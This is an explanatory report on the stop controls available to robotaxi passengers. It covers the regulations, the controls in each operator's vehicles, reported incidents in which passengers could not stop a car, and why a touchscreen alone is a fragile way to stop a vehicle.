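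### The United Nations and China

Two United Nations instruments will extend driverless vehicle approval well beyond the EU. Governments in the UN's vehicle regulation forum backed both in June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, while Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model that each country has to adopt into its own law. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The UN notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object (United Nations, 2026).

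Both instruments rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to the session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The safety case, which the manufacturer must submit, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists safe interaction between the user and the automated driving system (ADS) among the draft's main subjects.

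Under rules of this kind, an assessor's decision depends largely on the evidence for a particular design. An assessor could in principle accept an on-screen stop if trials showed that passengers found it quickly and that the display rarely froze, but reject a large red button that depended on an unreliable driving computer. The weakness is that assessors in different countries may reach different conclusions about the same control. Experts have drafted joint guidance to help them apply the rules consistently. The forum was due to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

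Governments are still negotiating when a user may switch off an automated driving system (ADS). GlobalAutoRegs summarises October 2026 proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the non-profit European Transport Safety Council. One would clarify that the ADS must respond to a user's request to deactivate it. Another would clarify that, in a car that relies on a person as back-up, the ADS should begin the handover only if that person is available to drive. The ADS would keep the vehicle under safe control throughout the handover and could take control back if the person drove unsafely.

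These proposals suit a car with a driver's seat. A robotaxi passenger has no driving controls to take over, so deactivating the ADS is useful only if the vehicle also stops. A rule that lets the ADS wait for a capable driver would not help that passenger.

At the same meeting, the United Kingdom proposed agreeing on definitions for several kinds of remote support, including "remote termination", which disables an ADS feature until someone lifts the restriction. It also suggested possible new requirements for how an ADS should behave when it expects remote support and none arrives.

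China has issued a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published it on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person in a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the ADS must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes stopping at the roadside unsafe. The ADS would need the same ability to pull over at a passenger's request.

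### The United States

US manufacturers do not need approval before they sell a vehicle. They certify themselves that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and NHTSA can check their work afterwards and order recalls. FMVSS 135, the brake standard for cars and other light vehicles, dates from 1995 and was written on the assumption that every vehicle has a human driver. It requires a foot pedal for the service brakes, which slow the vehicle in normal driving, and a hand or foot control for the parking brake.

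NHTSA's proposal of 26 June 2026 would apply these requirements only to vehicles with manual driving controls. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the "service brake control" in a vehicle without a pedal could be a part that nobody touches, such as an actuator that converts an electronic signal into a mechanical push. The vehicle would still have to stop within the same distances.

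On-board systems would have to activate both the service brakes and the parking brake. A vehicle that could brake only on an outside command would therefore not comply. Remote staff could still send a stop command if the vehicle could also brake without them. The requirement would not prevent manufacturers from fitting a hardwired button in the cabin.

NHTSA's reasons for removing the pedal include cost, design freedom and safety. A passenger might press the pedal by mistake and override an ADS that was driving correctly. This is a reasonable argument against a conventional pedal in front of a passenger's feet, but a weaker one against an emergency stop control, which designers can protect from accidental use and which can trigger a controlled stop.

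The proposal does not say what should replace the pedal for a passenger who needs to stop the vehicle. In a footnote, NHTSA says it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell the vehicle to stop, or how the ADS should respond. Sidley reports that the agency intends to rely on its power over safety defects for now and to address the matter later in performance standards for automated driving. The defect power lets NHTSA act against a dangerous stop control, but usually only after the vehicle is on the road, and it gives designers little guidance on what to build.

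NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* describes the change as ensuring that automated vehicles "can physically stop when commanded". The stopping-distance tests check this, but not whether the automated driving system brakes at the right moment or whether a passenger has any way to command a stop.

The proposal would also require the warning light for a brake fault to be visible from every seat, because NHTSA thinks passengers need the information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the agency is asking whether a phone app or another alert in the vehicle might work better. A passenger could learn during a trip that the brakes had a fault, but federal rules would not guarantee a control for ending the trip.

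The other change concerns the parking brake, which the current standard requires to work by friction. That rule dates from when the parking brake doubled as an emergency brake. NHTSA would allow other mechanisms, such as a mechanical lock on the drivetrain, if they could hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20% slope and stay engaged by purely mechanical means, so that a loss of power could not release them. Such a lock can hold a stationary vehicle but is poorly suited to slowing a moving one, so designers who wanted backup braking for a hardwired stop might have to provide it separately.

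The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in the United States and Canada. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), it urged NHTSA to settle how passenger stop controls and on-board braking would work together before removing the requirement for manual controls. It noted that a passenger's stop control might be separate from the main braking mechanism and might not count as part of either brake system. In that case, the brake standard would not cover the control, even if passengers depended on it.

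The association also wants vehicles to keep manual brake controls that passengers and first responders can use to override other commands in an emergency. It argues that these controls matter most when the vehicle has stopped working. NHTSA's worry about accidental use is fair, but it does not resolve the objection about timing. The pedal is the only physical stop control that federal rules guarantee, and the agency proposes to remove it before deciding what, if anything, should replace it for passengers.

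In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and write a full set of safety standards for automated vehicles first. Its evidence concerns vehicles that drove into construction zones and emergency scenes. It supports stricter rules for automated driving in general but does not address which control a passenger should have.

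In a separate NHTSA consultation on safety standards, the American Foundation for the Blind (2026) asked for some controls that passengers can find by touch, so that a blind passenger can, for example, quickly locate the button for calling an operator. This reason for physical controls applies even when all the software works.

At a law firm's request, NHTSA extended the comment period on the brake proposal from 27 July to 26 August (*Extension of comment period*, 2026). The existing standard applies until a final rule takes effect. Until then, a manufacturer that wants to sell a vehicle without a pedal can apply for an exemption.

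A standard that requires a foot-operated brake is a problem for the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, which is why a September 2026 audit examined how Tesla had certified it. The manufacturer of such a car needs either an exemption or a convincing argument that the car complies without a brake pedal. In neither case does the manufacturer have to show that passengers can stop the car, because the rule concerns the driver's brake. If NHTSA adopts its proposal, later vehicles will not have this problem.

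NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for developers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' October 2026 summary, possible chapters include the interface between people and the vehicle, accessible design, remote assistance and dealings with emergency responders. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. Several of these chapters could include recommendations on stop controls, but manufacturers would not be legally required to follow them.

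### Laws that require a shut-off

Some laws require a way to switch off automated driving, which may help explain the belief that every driverless vehicle must have a stop button. They generally give this power to a driver or a company employee. A 2016 amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that many European countries follow, accepted automated functions if they met UN technical rules or if the driver could override or switch them off. The treaty still required a driver, but a later amendment, in force since 2022, lets an automated driving system meet that requirement if it complies with national law.

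Rules for road tests often require direct human control because the technology is still unproven. China's 2021 national rules require that a test vehicle can switch to manual operation immediately in any situation, by a safe, quick and simple method. The British code of practice for trials calls for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready and able to resume control. Neither rule was written for untrained passengers. A brake pedal can meet either requirement, as can other controls that a trained person can reach in time.

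California's Vehicle Code requires a mechanism for engaging and disengaging the automated technology that is "easily accessible to the operator". This does not require a stop button for passengers, because the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, the person who causes the technology to engage. Tapping a button to start a ride does not make a passenger the operator. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles defines a passenger as someone who may summon a vehicle or enter a destination but does not engage the technology.

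In a Californian robotaxi, the accessible mechanism is therefore for the company that runs the vehicle. For passengers, the state's rules for driverless testing mainly require a two-way link through which remote staff can speak to them if a failure endangers them. A staff member may then be able to send a stop command, but the passenger must first wait for an answer, explain the problem and persuade the staff member to act.

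Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required that a technical supervisor, who usually works remotely, be able to deactivate a driverless vehicle at any time. The vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It must also do so if the radio link to the supervisor fails, just as factory machines with wireless emergency stops must stop when they lose the signal. This protects passengers if the connection is lost, but the vehicle still depends on its own automation to carry out the supervisor's command.

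## What stop controls do robotaxis have now?

The law mostly leaves the choice of stop control to manufacturers, and the controls vary considerably among the robotaxis on the road in 2026. Tesla, Waymo and Amazon-owned Zoox all let a passenger ask the vehicle to pull over by touching a screen. Some vehicles also have a physical button above the seats. In Tesla's Cybercab, a passenger can press this button to ask the vehicle to pull over, but in Zoox's vehicles it only calls the company.

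The table lists the main passenger controls, including those of MOIA (Volkswagen's ride-sharing company) and Apollo Go (the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu). The operators' passenger guides do not describe the wiring, so the third column gives only what can be inferred from their instructions and from news reports.

| Control | Form | Path of the signal, as far as known | Action |
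|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercab, Pull Over | On-screen, also in the app | To the ADS | Pull over |
| Cybercab, STOP | Physical button | To the ADS, by an undisclosed route | Pull over and call support |
| Cybercab, door lever pulled fully | Physical lever | Opens the door; undisclosed after that | Stop in lane, or possibly pull over at high speed |
| Waymo, Pull over | On-screen, also in the app | To the ADS | Pull over |
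| Zoox, Pull Over | On-screen | To the ADS, with staff confirming the request | Pull over |
| Zoox, Emergency Call Button | Physical button | To remote support | Call; staff can request a pull-over |
| MOIA, SOS/Stop | Physical button | To the control centre | Call |
| Apollo Go, SOS | Button of unreported type | To remote support | Call |

### The Tesla Cybercab

Cybercab rides have begun in Austin, Texas, and NHTSA's audit covers about 1,000 of the cars, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Wants Firefighters to Move Its Cybercab With a Touchscreen During Emergencies* (2026). Tesla's *Rider Guide* (September 2026) explains how a passenger can stop a Cybercab.

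Tesla recommends that passengers use the Pull Over button on the touchscreen to end a ride when "the situation is not immediately dangerous". They can also use the phone app or press a physical STOP button overhead, between the dome lights. In each case, the car should pull over as soon as it safely can, though Tesla warns that this may take longer on a highway.

Tesla describes a press of the STOP button as an "immediate pull over request", but the car still has to find somewhere to stop. The press also ends the ride and connects the passenger to support staff. Tesla's advice on when to use the button is not quite consistent. In its cabin overview, Tesla reserves the button for emergencies, but in its emergency chapter it offers the button as an alternative to the on-screen one when there is no immediate danger.

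The STOP button is a physical control, so it stays in one place whatever the touchscreen is showing. Klender reported in *Tesla Cybercab includes this small but significant feature*, before the car went into production, that the button and the door releases also have Braille. A blind passenger who knows roughly where the button is can therefore identify it by touch.

Tesla's physical STOP button commands the same action as the icon on the screen. The guide does not describe the wiring, so the button may not be a hardwired stop. It might bypass the touchscreen and still work if the display froze. But it only commands the car to pull over, and nothing in Tesla's description suggests that pressing it would help if the driving computer had failed.

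Passengers can also stop a Tesla robotaxi with the door lever. Lifting it gently opens the door when the car is parked, but does not stop a ride in progress. Pulling it firmly all the way up releases the door mechanically. Once the door opens, the car ends the trip and stops in its lane "as soon as safely possible", though at high speed, such as on a highway, it might pull over instead. Tesla tells passengers to pull the lever all the way up if they are in imminent danger, or if the ride does not stop after they have asked the car to pull over.

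Tesla provides this lever as a fallback in case a pull-over request fails, but it is unclear whether the same fault could also disable the lever. The lever mechanically opens the door but does not apply the brakes. The car then has to detect the open door and respond, and because it may respond by pulling over, a computer must be choosing the manoeuvre. If a separate unit can brake the car without the ADS, the lever would protect passengers from a frozen ADS, at least at city speeds. If the ADS itself handles the open door, one fault could disable both the lever and the STOP button.

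Several details could also defeat a frightened passenger:

- A half-hearted pull on the lever does nothing during a ride, so someone might try it once and conclude that it does not work.
- Tesla gives no time after which a passenger should assume that a pull-over request has failed. From the inside, a car that is still looking for a safe place may seem much like one that is ignoring the request.
- The chapter on doors describes the mechanical release as intended only for a loss of power, which contradicts the emergency instructions.

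Using the lever also means opening a door, which swings outwards and upwards, while the car is moving. Tesla warns that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident and even death. The warning is reasonable, but passengers who heed it must weigh the consequences before they act, which ISO's factory standard is meant to prevent.

The Cybercab also differs from factory machines in how it restarts after a stop. A factory emergency stop stays engaged until someone resets it. According to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for firefighters and other responders, the car should stop driving itself and park if a door opens and stays open, or if a passenger's seat belt comes undone. Tesla recommends that responders block the door or keep it open so that the car does not start driving itself again.

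Tesla tells passengers that the car may pull over or cancel the ride if it detects improper use of the seat belt, but does not present unbuckling as a way to stop the car. A passenger who unbuckled for this purpose would lose the belt's protection just before the car braked.

### The earlier Model Y robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025 with Model Y cars, which have ordinary driving controls. The driver's seat was empty, but a safety operator rode in the front passenger seat, out of reach of the pedals.

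Just before the launch, Notebookcheck's *Tesla robotaxi interface leaks on Model Y* described a snapshot of a developer screen in one of the cars. The screen had two very large buttons, "Pull Over" and "Emergency Stop", though Notebookcheck cautioned that they might not appear in the final version. Having both options suits a trained employee who can judge whether there is time to reach the kerb.

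The safety operators may have had a physical control as well. Robotaxi passengers noticed that the operators kept their fingers over the button that normally opens the front passenger door. When owners of ordinary Model Ys pressed the same button while Tesla's driver-assistance software was driving, nothing happened. Aregay, in *Elon Musk Responds to The Suggestion*, infers that Tesla had turned it into an emergency brake for the robotaxis. Some of Tesla's supporters thought the operators were just resting a hand near the door handle. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied with laughing emojis to a video mocking the controversy and did not explain what the button did.

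If the inference is right, the operators could find the control without looking and keep a finger on it for the whole ride. Its signal would still have been electronic, since the button normally opens the door electronically. It is unknown whether the signal passed through the ADS.

By 2026 Tesla was running Model Y robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) describes a Support icon on the front and rear touchscreens that opens a two-way call. As in the Cybercab, opening a door or unbuckling a seat belt should make the car stop driving itself and park.

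The plan also lists events that disable autonomous driving until a Tesla representative has reviewed the incident and switched it back on. These include a collision, a police stop and a command from Tesla, but no action by a passenger. So although a passenger can interrupt the driving by opening a door, they apparently need Tesla's help to make sure the car stays stopped.

### Waymo's on-screen control

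Waymo's stop controls are on screens. Passengers can tap "Pull over" in the phone app or, according to Waymo's *In-car features*, find the option under the cabin preferences on the in-car screen. The car then looks for a safe place to stop unless the passenger cancels the request. Support staff may call to check on the passenger, but the car does not need their approval to stop.

An apparently older version of Waymo's *In-car features* describes the Pull over button as being directly on the passenger screen. If that version is older, Waymo has since added a step to reaching the button on the screen, and a passenger without a phone to hand now has to know that it is in the same menu as the temperature. That menu may be a sensible place for people who want to get out a street early, but it is a poor one for an emergency because a passenger in a hurry may not think to look there.

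A Waymo built from an ordinary car also has a steering wheel and a brake pedal. Waymo lets passengers use the screens and the physical seat and window controls but prohibits them from using anything else. PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*, an account of riding in a Waymo Jaguar in Austin, reports that the ride will stop if anyone tries to sit in the driver's seat or touches the steering wheel or other controls. The driver's controls may therefore work as an unofficial physical stop, but a passenger belted into the back seat would have to climb forward to reach them. PYMNTS does not report whether the car would brake where it was or pull over.

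Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* quotes a statement from Waymo about its other safety features. Riders can call 911 through the app, which also alerts Waymo's support staff, and can change their destination during the trip. Jalopnik objected that nearly all of these tools are indirect. That is true, but a passenger worried about harassment from outside may be safer in a car that keeps driving than in one that stops at once.

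### Buttons that make a call

Zoox's robotaxi has no driving controls and no fixed front or back. Its four passengers sit in two facing rows, with a touchscreen beside each seat. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) describes a Pull Over button at the bottom of each screen. After someone presses it, Zoox's staff speak to the passengers to confirm the request, and the vehicle "will then pull over at the earliest and safest opportunity". Read literally, this means the vehicle pulls over only after staff have confirmed the request, though it may start looking for a place to stop during the call. The manual does not specify what happens if the call fails.

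Zoox's robotaxi has an illuminated Emergency Call Button above each row of seats. Pressing it calls Zoox's staff, who can ask the vehicle to pull over. It does not directly stop the vehicle or contact the emergency services, and according to the manual there may be a short delay before the call connects. The button seems the natural one to press if the vehicle is driving dangerously, but at 50 km/h the vehicle would travel about 140 metres during a ten-second call.

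Zoox tells passengers to use an Emergency Door Handle if they cannot reach the staff and have to get out. Each vehicle has two, in diagonally opposite window wells, and the passenger has to pull the handle while pushing the adjacent door. Unlike Tesla, Zoox does not tell passengers how a moving vehicle would respond to an open door.

Zoox gives its own employees a more powerful control. Its test cars have a red button in the middle of the dashboard that disengages autonomous mode, according to its instructions for emergency responders in Texas (Zoox, 2025). Those cars carry a safety operator who can take over the driving. The robotaxi has no driving controls, so such a button would also have to apply the brakes.

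Passengers can set off the call button by accident while reading its Braille. Evinced's *Zoox, accessibility, and the curb* recounts how this happened to Lucy Greco, a blind accessibility expert who visited Las Vegas to try the service. The only Braille she found in the cabin was on the Emergency Call Button, and the light pressure of her fingers as she read it set off a call. Staff asked her not to press the button again unless there was an emergency. The false alarm led only to a short conversation, but the same touch on a button that stopped the vehicle could end the ride. Designers who want passengers to read a stop button by touch should therefore put the Braille beside it or require a firmer press.

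Zoox redesigned its robotaxi in June 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), the new version has a more visible touchscreen and two-way audio at the door, which should help people outside speak to staff.

A button's label can also suggest a function that the instructions don't mention. MOIA's test vehicles have two buttons above the seat, one with a phone icon for ordinary questions and a red one marked SOS/Stop. The company tells passengers that the red button immediately connects them to the fleet control centre and that the safety driver will also help, but it doesn't tell them that the vehicle will stop. "Stop" may refer to something the control centre or the vehicle does after the call begins, but a passenger would reasonably expect pressing the button to stop the vehicle.

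For now, the safety driver can brake, which makes up for much of this uncertainty. MOIA will need a clearer answer before it removes the driver. The company warns that passengers who misuse the button may be excluded from the test rides. The warning should discourage pranks, but it also gives anxious passengers a reason to hesitate before pressing the button.

Motional's red button is an older kind of control, meant for staff. In a 2021 article about how employees could raise safety problems, Motional described it as a physical control for "urgent, dynamic concerns". The company also used the name "red button" for an internal reporting system, in which a press starts an investigation but does not automatically halt operations. It is unclear from the article whether passengers in a Motional robotaxi in 2026 have such a button or would be allowed to use it.

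### When nobody answers

A button that calls remote support depends on the staff and the connection at the other end. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped during an outage in the Chinese city of Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction", Courthouse News reported. Passengers whose cars would not move needed the same link to remote support as someone trying to stop a moving car.

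One passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told help was coming, and eventually opened the door and got out alone. Another passenger, a man surnamed Lu, was stuck for nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road with lorries passing on both sides. According to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, he called the SOS system useless and provided a video that showed it repeatedly cutting off his calls to the number on the rear screen. He finally got through on a different number.

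Insurance Journal (2026) reports a similar case, possibly involving the same man. A passenger on an expressway needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which then asked him to stay in the car. Police reported no injuries. Baidu did not respond to Insurance Journal's request for comment.

Neither the police nor Baidu explained why the calls failed, but overload is a plausible reason. Companies staff support centres for the number of calls they expect, so a fault that stops 100 cars at once could produce more calls than staff can answer. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault both stops the cars and prevents passengers from reaching help.

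Operators have different fallbacks for when staff do not answer or the connection fails. A Waymo or Cybercab passenger can have the car pull over without waiting for a person to answer. If a Model Y robotaxi loses its connection, Tesla plans for the car to try to pull over at the nearest safe place. A Zoox passenger can use the door handle. The reports from Wuhan do not establish whether Apollo Go's SOS button can stop a moving car unless staff answer.

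### Passengers who could not get the car to stop

In November 2026 the British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson described a Cybercab ride in Texas in his *Sunday Times* column. According to Potter's summary, *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, the car drove normally at first, then ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that Clarkson could not see. At his destination it kept going, with a message that it was searching for a safe place to pull over, and passed several places that looked suitable to him. Al Bayan's *تاكسي تسلا ذاتي القيادة يتمرد على إعلامي «توب غير» ويرفض التوقف* (2026) adds that the car did not respond to requests to open its doors.

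According to Tesla's guide, Clarkson could have used the touchscreen, the app, the STOP button or the door lever to stop the car. Potter does not report which of these he tried or any reply from Tesla, and the evidence is one columnist's account of one ride. Still, the incident shows a weakness in the design. Clarkson said the car was already trying to pull over but could not select a place to stop. Pressing Pull Over or STOP would have requested the same action again. Only the door lever commands a different action, and a passenger who had not read the guide would have little reason to expect a door lever to brake the car.

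A Waymo passenger, Elliot Slade, had a more dangerous ride on Highway 101 near San Francisco in May 2026. He told a local television station that the car drove through cones into a construction zone and then sped up, while a highway patrol car chased it and someone shouted "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential area. ABC11's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that Slade and his fiancé feared for their lives.

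Waymo replied that it had identified improvements for construction zones and had restricted its cars' freeway access in the meantime. It also recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars. Records showed seven such cases on Bay Area roads in a single day. Slade's car would normally have offered him the Pull over option on its screen and in the app, but ABC11 does not report whether he used it. In its published answer, Waymo addressed how the cars drive but did not explain what a passenger should do when one drives into a closed road.

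Speaking to a support agent does not guarantee a quick stop either. In a case reported in January 2025, a Waymo taking a man to an airport in Arizona drove in circles around a car park while he was on the phone to an agent. Waymo said the incident had delayed him by about five minutes and that a software update had since fixed the fault.

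## What goes wrong when a touchscreen is the only control?

An on-screen stop button works only if the screen has power, is showing the page with the button, and registers the touch. The display computer must also be running properly, its message must reach the automated driving system (ADS), and the ADS must act on it. A passenger who taps the screen and feels no braking usually cannot tell which of these failed.

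The table compares this chain with a hardwired stop of the factory kind.

| Step | On-screen stop | Hardwired button |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The screen and its computer need power | Losing power has the same effect as pressing the button |
| Finding the control | The right page must be showing | The button is always in the same place |
| Touch | A sensor must detect a small electrical change | Pressure from any object separates the contacts |
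| Processing | The display software must be running | None |
| Signal | A message must cross the vehicle's network | The current in one circuit stops |
| Action | The ADS must respond | The brake unit must respond |

### Power and the page on display

A car's screens run on its low-voltage electrical system, which is separate from the large battery that drives the wheels. In the Cybercab, a 48-volt battery under the bonnet powers the touchscreen as well as the seats, windows, door locks and lights. Tesla warns emergency crews that this supply may fail after a collision or once the airbags have deployed, in which case the touchscreen won't work. It gives a similar warning for its Model Y robotaxis.

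If a passenger needs to stop the car, losing the screen in a severe crash is less dangerous than losing it while the car keeps driving. When the Cybercab's airbags deploy, the module that fires them also triggers a fuse that shuts down the high-voltage system, so the motor has no power. But a loose connector behind the display could blank the screen without affecting the motor or the ADS, so the car would keep driving.

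If the Cybercab's screen went blank, a passenger would need a physical control, either the overhead STOP button or the door lever. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* recommends that passengers open the doors from the touchscreen when possible. Someone who has followed that advice on every ride may never have touched the lever before needing it.

A touchscreen can have power and still show the wrong page. In September 2026, within days of the Cybercab's launch in Austin, two riders got into cars whose screens showed a page for driving by hand. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) describes a grey box that appeared to work as a joystick, beside buttons for stopping the car and sounding the horn. Neither rider could move the car with the box, and one of them, David Moss, also could not open any apps.

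Both cars seem to have visited a charging station shortly before, so the page may have been left over from there. It is unclear whether the normal Pull Over button was still available. Nobody was in danger, and the physical STOP button would have been in its usual place. But a passenger who had learned where to find the on-screen button would have faced a different layout. Designers can reduce this risk by always reserving a strip of the screen for the stop button.

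### How a screen senses a finger

Nearly all modern car touchscreens are capacitive, which means they detect a finger by its effect on an electric field. Two sets of transparent conducting strips lie under the cover glass, one running across the screen and the other up and down. A controller chip applies a rapidly changing voltage to each strip in the first set and measures how much charge reaches the strips in the second. A finger conducts electricity, so it draws away part of the field at the nearest crossings, and the measured charge falls there. The chip scans the whole grid many times a second and calculates the finger's position from these drops. Pressing harder helps only because it flattens the fingertip over a slightly larger area.

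The signal weakens quickly as the finger moves away from the strips. To a first approximation, the finger and the strips act as the two plates of a capacitor, with the cover glass between them. Their capacitance is

C = ε₀A / (d₁/k₁ + d₂/k₂ + …)

where A is the area of contact, ε₀ is a constant, and each layer between the plates has a thickness d and a relative permittivity k, which measures how readily it transmits the field.

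If the glass is 1 mm thick with a permittivity of 7, the sum in brackets is about 0.14 mm for a bare finger. A dry glove 2 mm thick with a permittivity of 2 adds 1 mm, which cuts the capacitance to about one-eighth. The chip ignores small changes in capacitance so that electrical noise does not register as a touch, and it may ignore a gloved finger for the same reason. Firefighters' gloves have several insulating layers and may be thicker than 2 mm.

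A drop of water on the glass alters the electric field between neighbouring strips, and the chip may register it as a finger or miscalculate the position of a real one. A film of water changes the field over a large area, which many chips classify as a resting palm and ignore. Sweat and blood contain salt and conduct better than rainwater, so they are likely to cause at least as much trouble.

If a touchscreen is not sensitive enough to detect a gloved finger, pressing its stop button does nothing. Manufacturers can make the screen more sensitive, but it then becomes harder to distinguish a finger from a raindrop, so rain may stop the car.

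A damaged touchscreen may show a normal-looking stop button that does not respond, because the display and the touch sensor are separate layers. A crack confined to the cover glass may leave the sensor working, but one that cuts a conducting strip can disable a whole band of the screen. Older resistive touchscreens, which detect two layers being pushed together, work with gloves, but they are usually less clear and scratch more easily. They also still depend on every later step between the touch and the vehicle stopping.

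### Displays that failed in service

Tesla's 2021 recall is a well-documented case of touchscreens wearing out. It covered about 135,000 cars, Model S from 2012 to 2018 and Model X from 2016 to 2018, whose display computers stored their data on an 8-gigabyte flash memory chip. Each block of the chip could be erased only about 3,000 times. The computer wrote to the chip constantly, erasing each block about 1.4 times a day in average use. At that rate, the chip would wear out in a little under six years.

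Once the chip in Tesla's display computer wore out, the screen could go blank permanently. Drivers then lost the rear-view camera image, the controls for clearing the windscreen, and the chimes for the turn signals and driver-assistance warnings. They could still steer and brake because neither depended on the display computer. NHTSA found that over 30% of the units built in some months had failed, and Tesla had acknowledged to the agency that all the units would eventually fail.

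Tesla replaced the parts but disputed that the wear was a safety defect, arguing that nobody could reasonably expect such a component to last as long as the car. That is a fair argument about consumer electronics, but it is also a good reason not to make such a component the only way to stop a vehicle. Drivers of the recalled cars could still use the brake pedal when the screen went blank.

Displays have also failed for reasons other than age. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 130,000 newer cars because the display's processor could overheat during fast charging or while the car prepared for it, causing the screen to respond slowly or go blank. Tesla fixed the fault with a software update that better controlled the processor's temperature. Robotaxis may fast-charge between rides, so a similar fault could appear just as a ride begins. In January 2025 Tesla recalled about 239,000 more cars because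 a circuit board in the car's computer could short-circuit during start-up and disable the rear-view camera.

None of these cases involved a passenger who was unable to stop a robotaxi. A robotaxi operator can also manage a worn-out display better than a private owner can, by monitoring it remotely and taking the car out of service. The remaining risk is that a screen fails during a ride. If a screen restarted once in every 100 hours of driving and took a minute to recover, it would be unavailable for 1 minute in 6,000. This risk would be small if emergencies were unrelated to computer faults, but a single power fault could both cause an emergency and blank the screen.

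A slow display may be worse than a blank one, because a passenger who sees a blank screen knows to try something else. When the stop button is visible but takes several seconds to respond, the passenger may keep tapping it, and on some screens the second tap could land on a "cancel" option that has just appeared.

### From the display to the brakes

After the display registers a touch, the message crosses the vehicle's internal network, usually through a gateway that filters what the entertainment system may send to the driving computers. Manufacturers have good reason to make this filter strict. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took over a Jeep Cherokee through its internet-connected entertainment system. They reached the network that carried driving commands and could cut the engine's power on a motorway and disable the brakes at low speed. Fiat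 Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in response.

An on-screen stop request has to pass through the gateway that separates the touchscreen from the driving systems. If that route carries only stop requests, attackers can do little with it, though they could still use it to stop vehicles in traffic. The gateway could also block a genuine request if it is too restrictive or if its filter has an error after a software update.

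A stop request from a phone normally travels over the mobile network to the company's servers and then to the car, so it can fail in a tunnel or during a server fault even if both the phone and the car are working. A screen in the car can avoid this by communicating directly with the automated driving system.

The ADS has to respond to the stop request, and a message on the screen may be the passenger's only evidence that it has. Jeremy Clarkson's Cybercab reportedly displayed such a message but kept driving. Every step before the ADS's response may have worked in that case.

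A Cybercab with connectivity or hardware problems flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place, according to the plan for emergency responders quoted in The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released*. This may help a passenger whose screen has failed, if the car treats a dead screen as a hardware problem and the ADS can still carry out the manoeuvre.

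### Outages that affect a whole fleet

When many vehicles depend on the same servers and staff, one fault can disable all their help buttons at once. During the Wuhan outage of March 2026, passengers in Apollo Go cars made SOS calls that cut off or brought no help. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a similar failure earlier in San Francisco. Wired reported in July 2022 that Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for about 20 minutes on 18 May, and that its staff could not see where the cars were or speak to the people in them. A separate outage on 28 June affected nearly 60 vehicles and lasted about 90 minutes.

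A stop request that needs approval from remote staff could be delayed even when the connection works. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo later explained that so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers. An emergency crew's call to have a car moved could be delayed in the same way, especially during a citywide problem, when many other calls are likely to come in at the same time.

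### How emergency crews immobilise a Cybercab

Firefighters and police officers need a stationary robotaxi to stay still while they work around it, and they need to be able to move it if it is in the way. The Cybercab has several physical ways to keep it still, but moving it under its own power depends on the screen.

In its guide for responders, dated 8 June 2026, Tesla sets out how to immobilise the car:

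1. Call Tesla's support line, or speak through the microphones and speakers on the pillars behind the doors, and ask staff to immobilise the car.
2. "Cage" the car by blocking it in front, behind and at the sides, where its cameras can see the obstacles.
3. Chock the wheels.
4. Open a door and keep it open, or unbuckle a passenger's seat belt.

Tesla tells crews to cage the car before touching it if staff do not answer, and to wait for a representative to confirm that automated driving is off before doing any significant work on the car. This is sensible when there is time, but a crew may not be able to wait if someone inside the car is injured.

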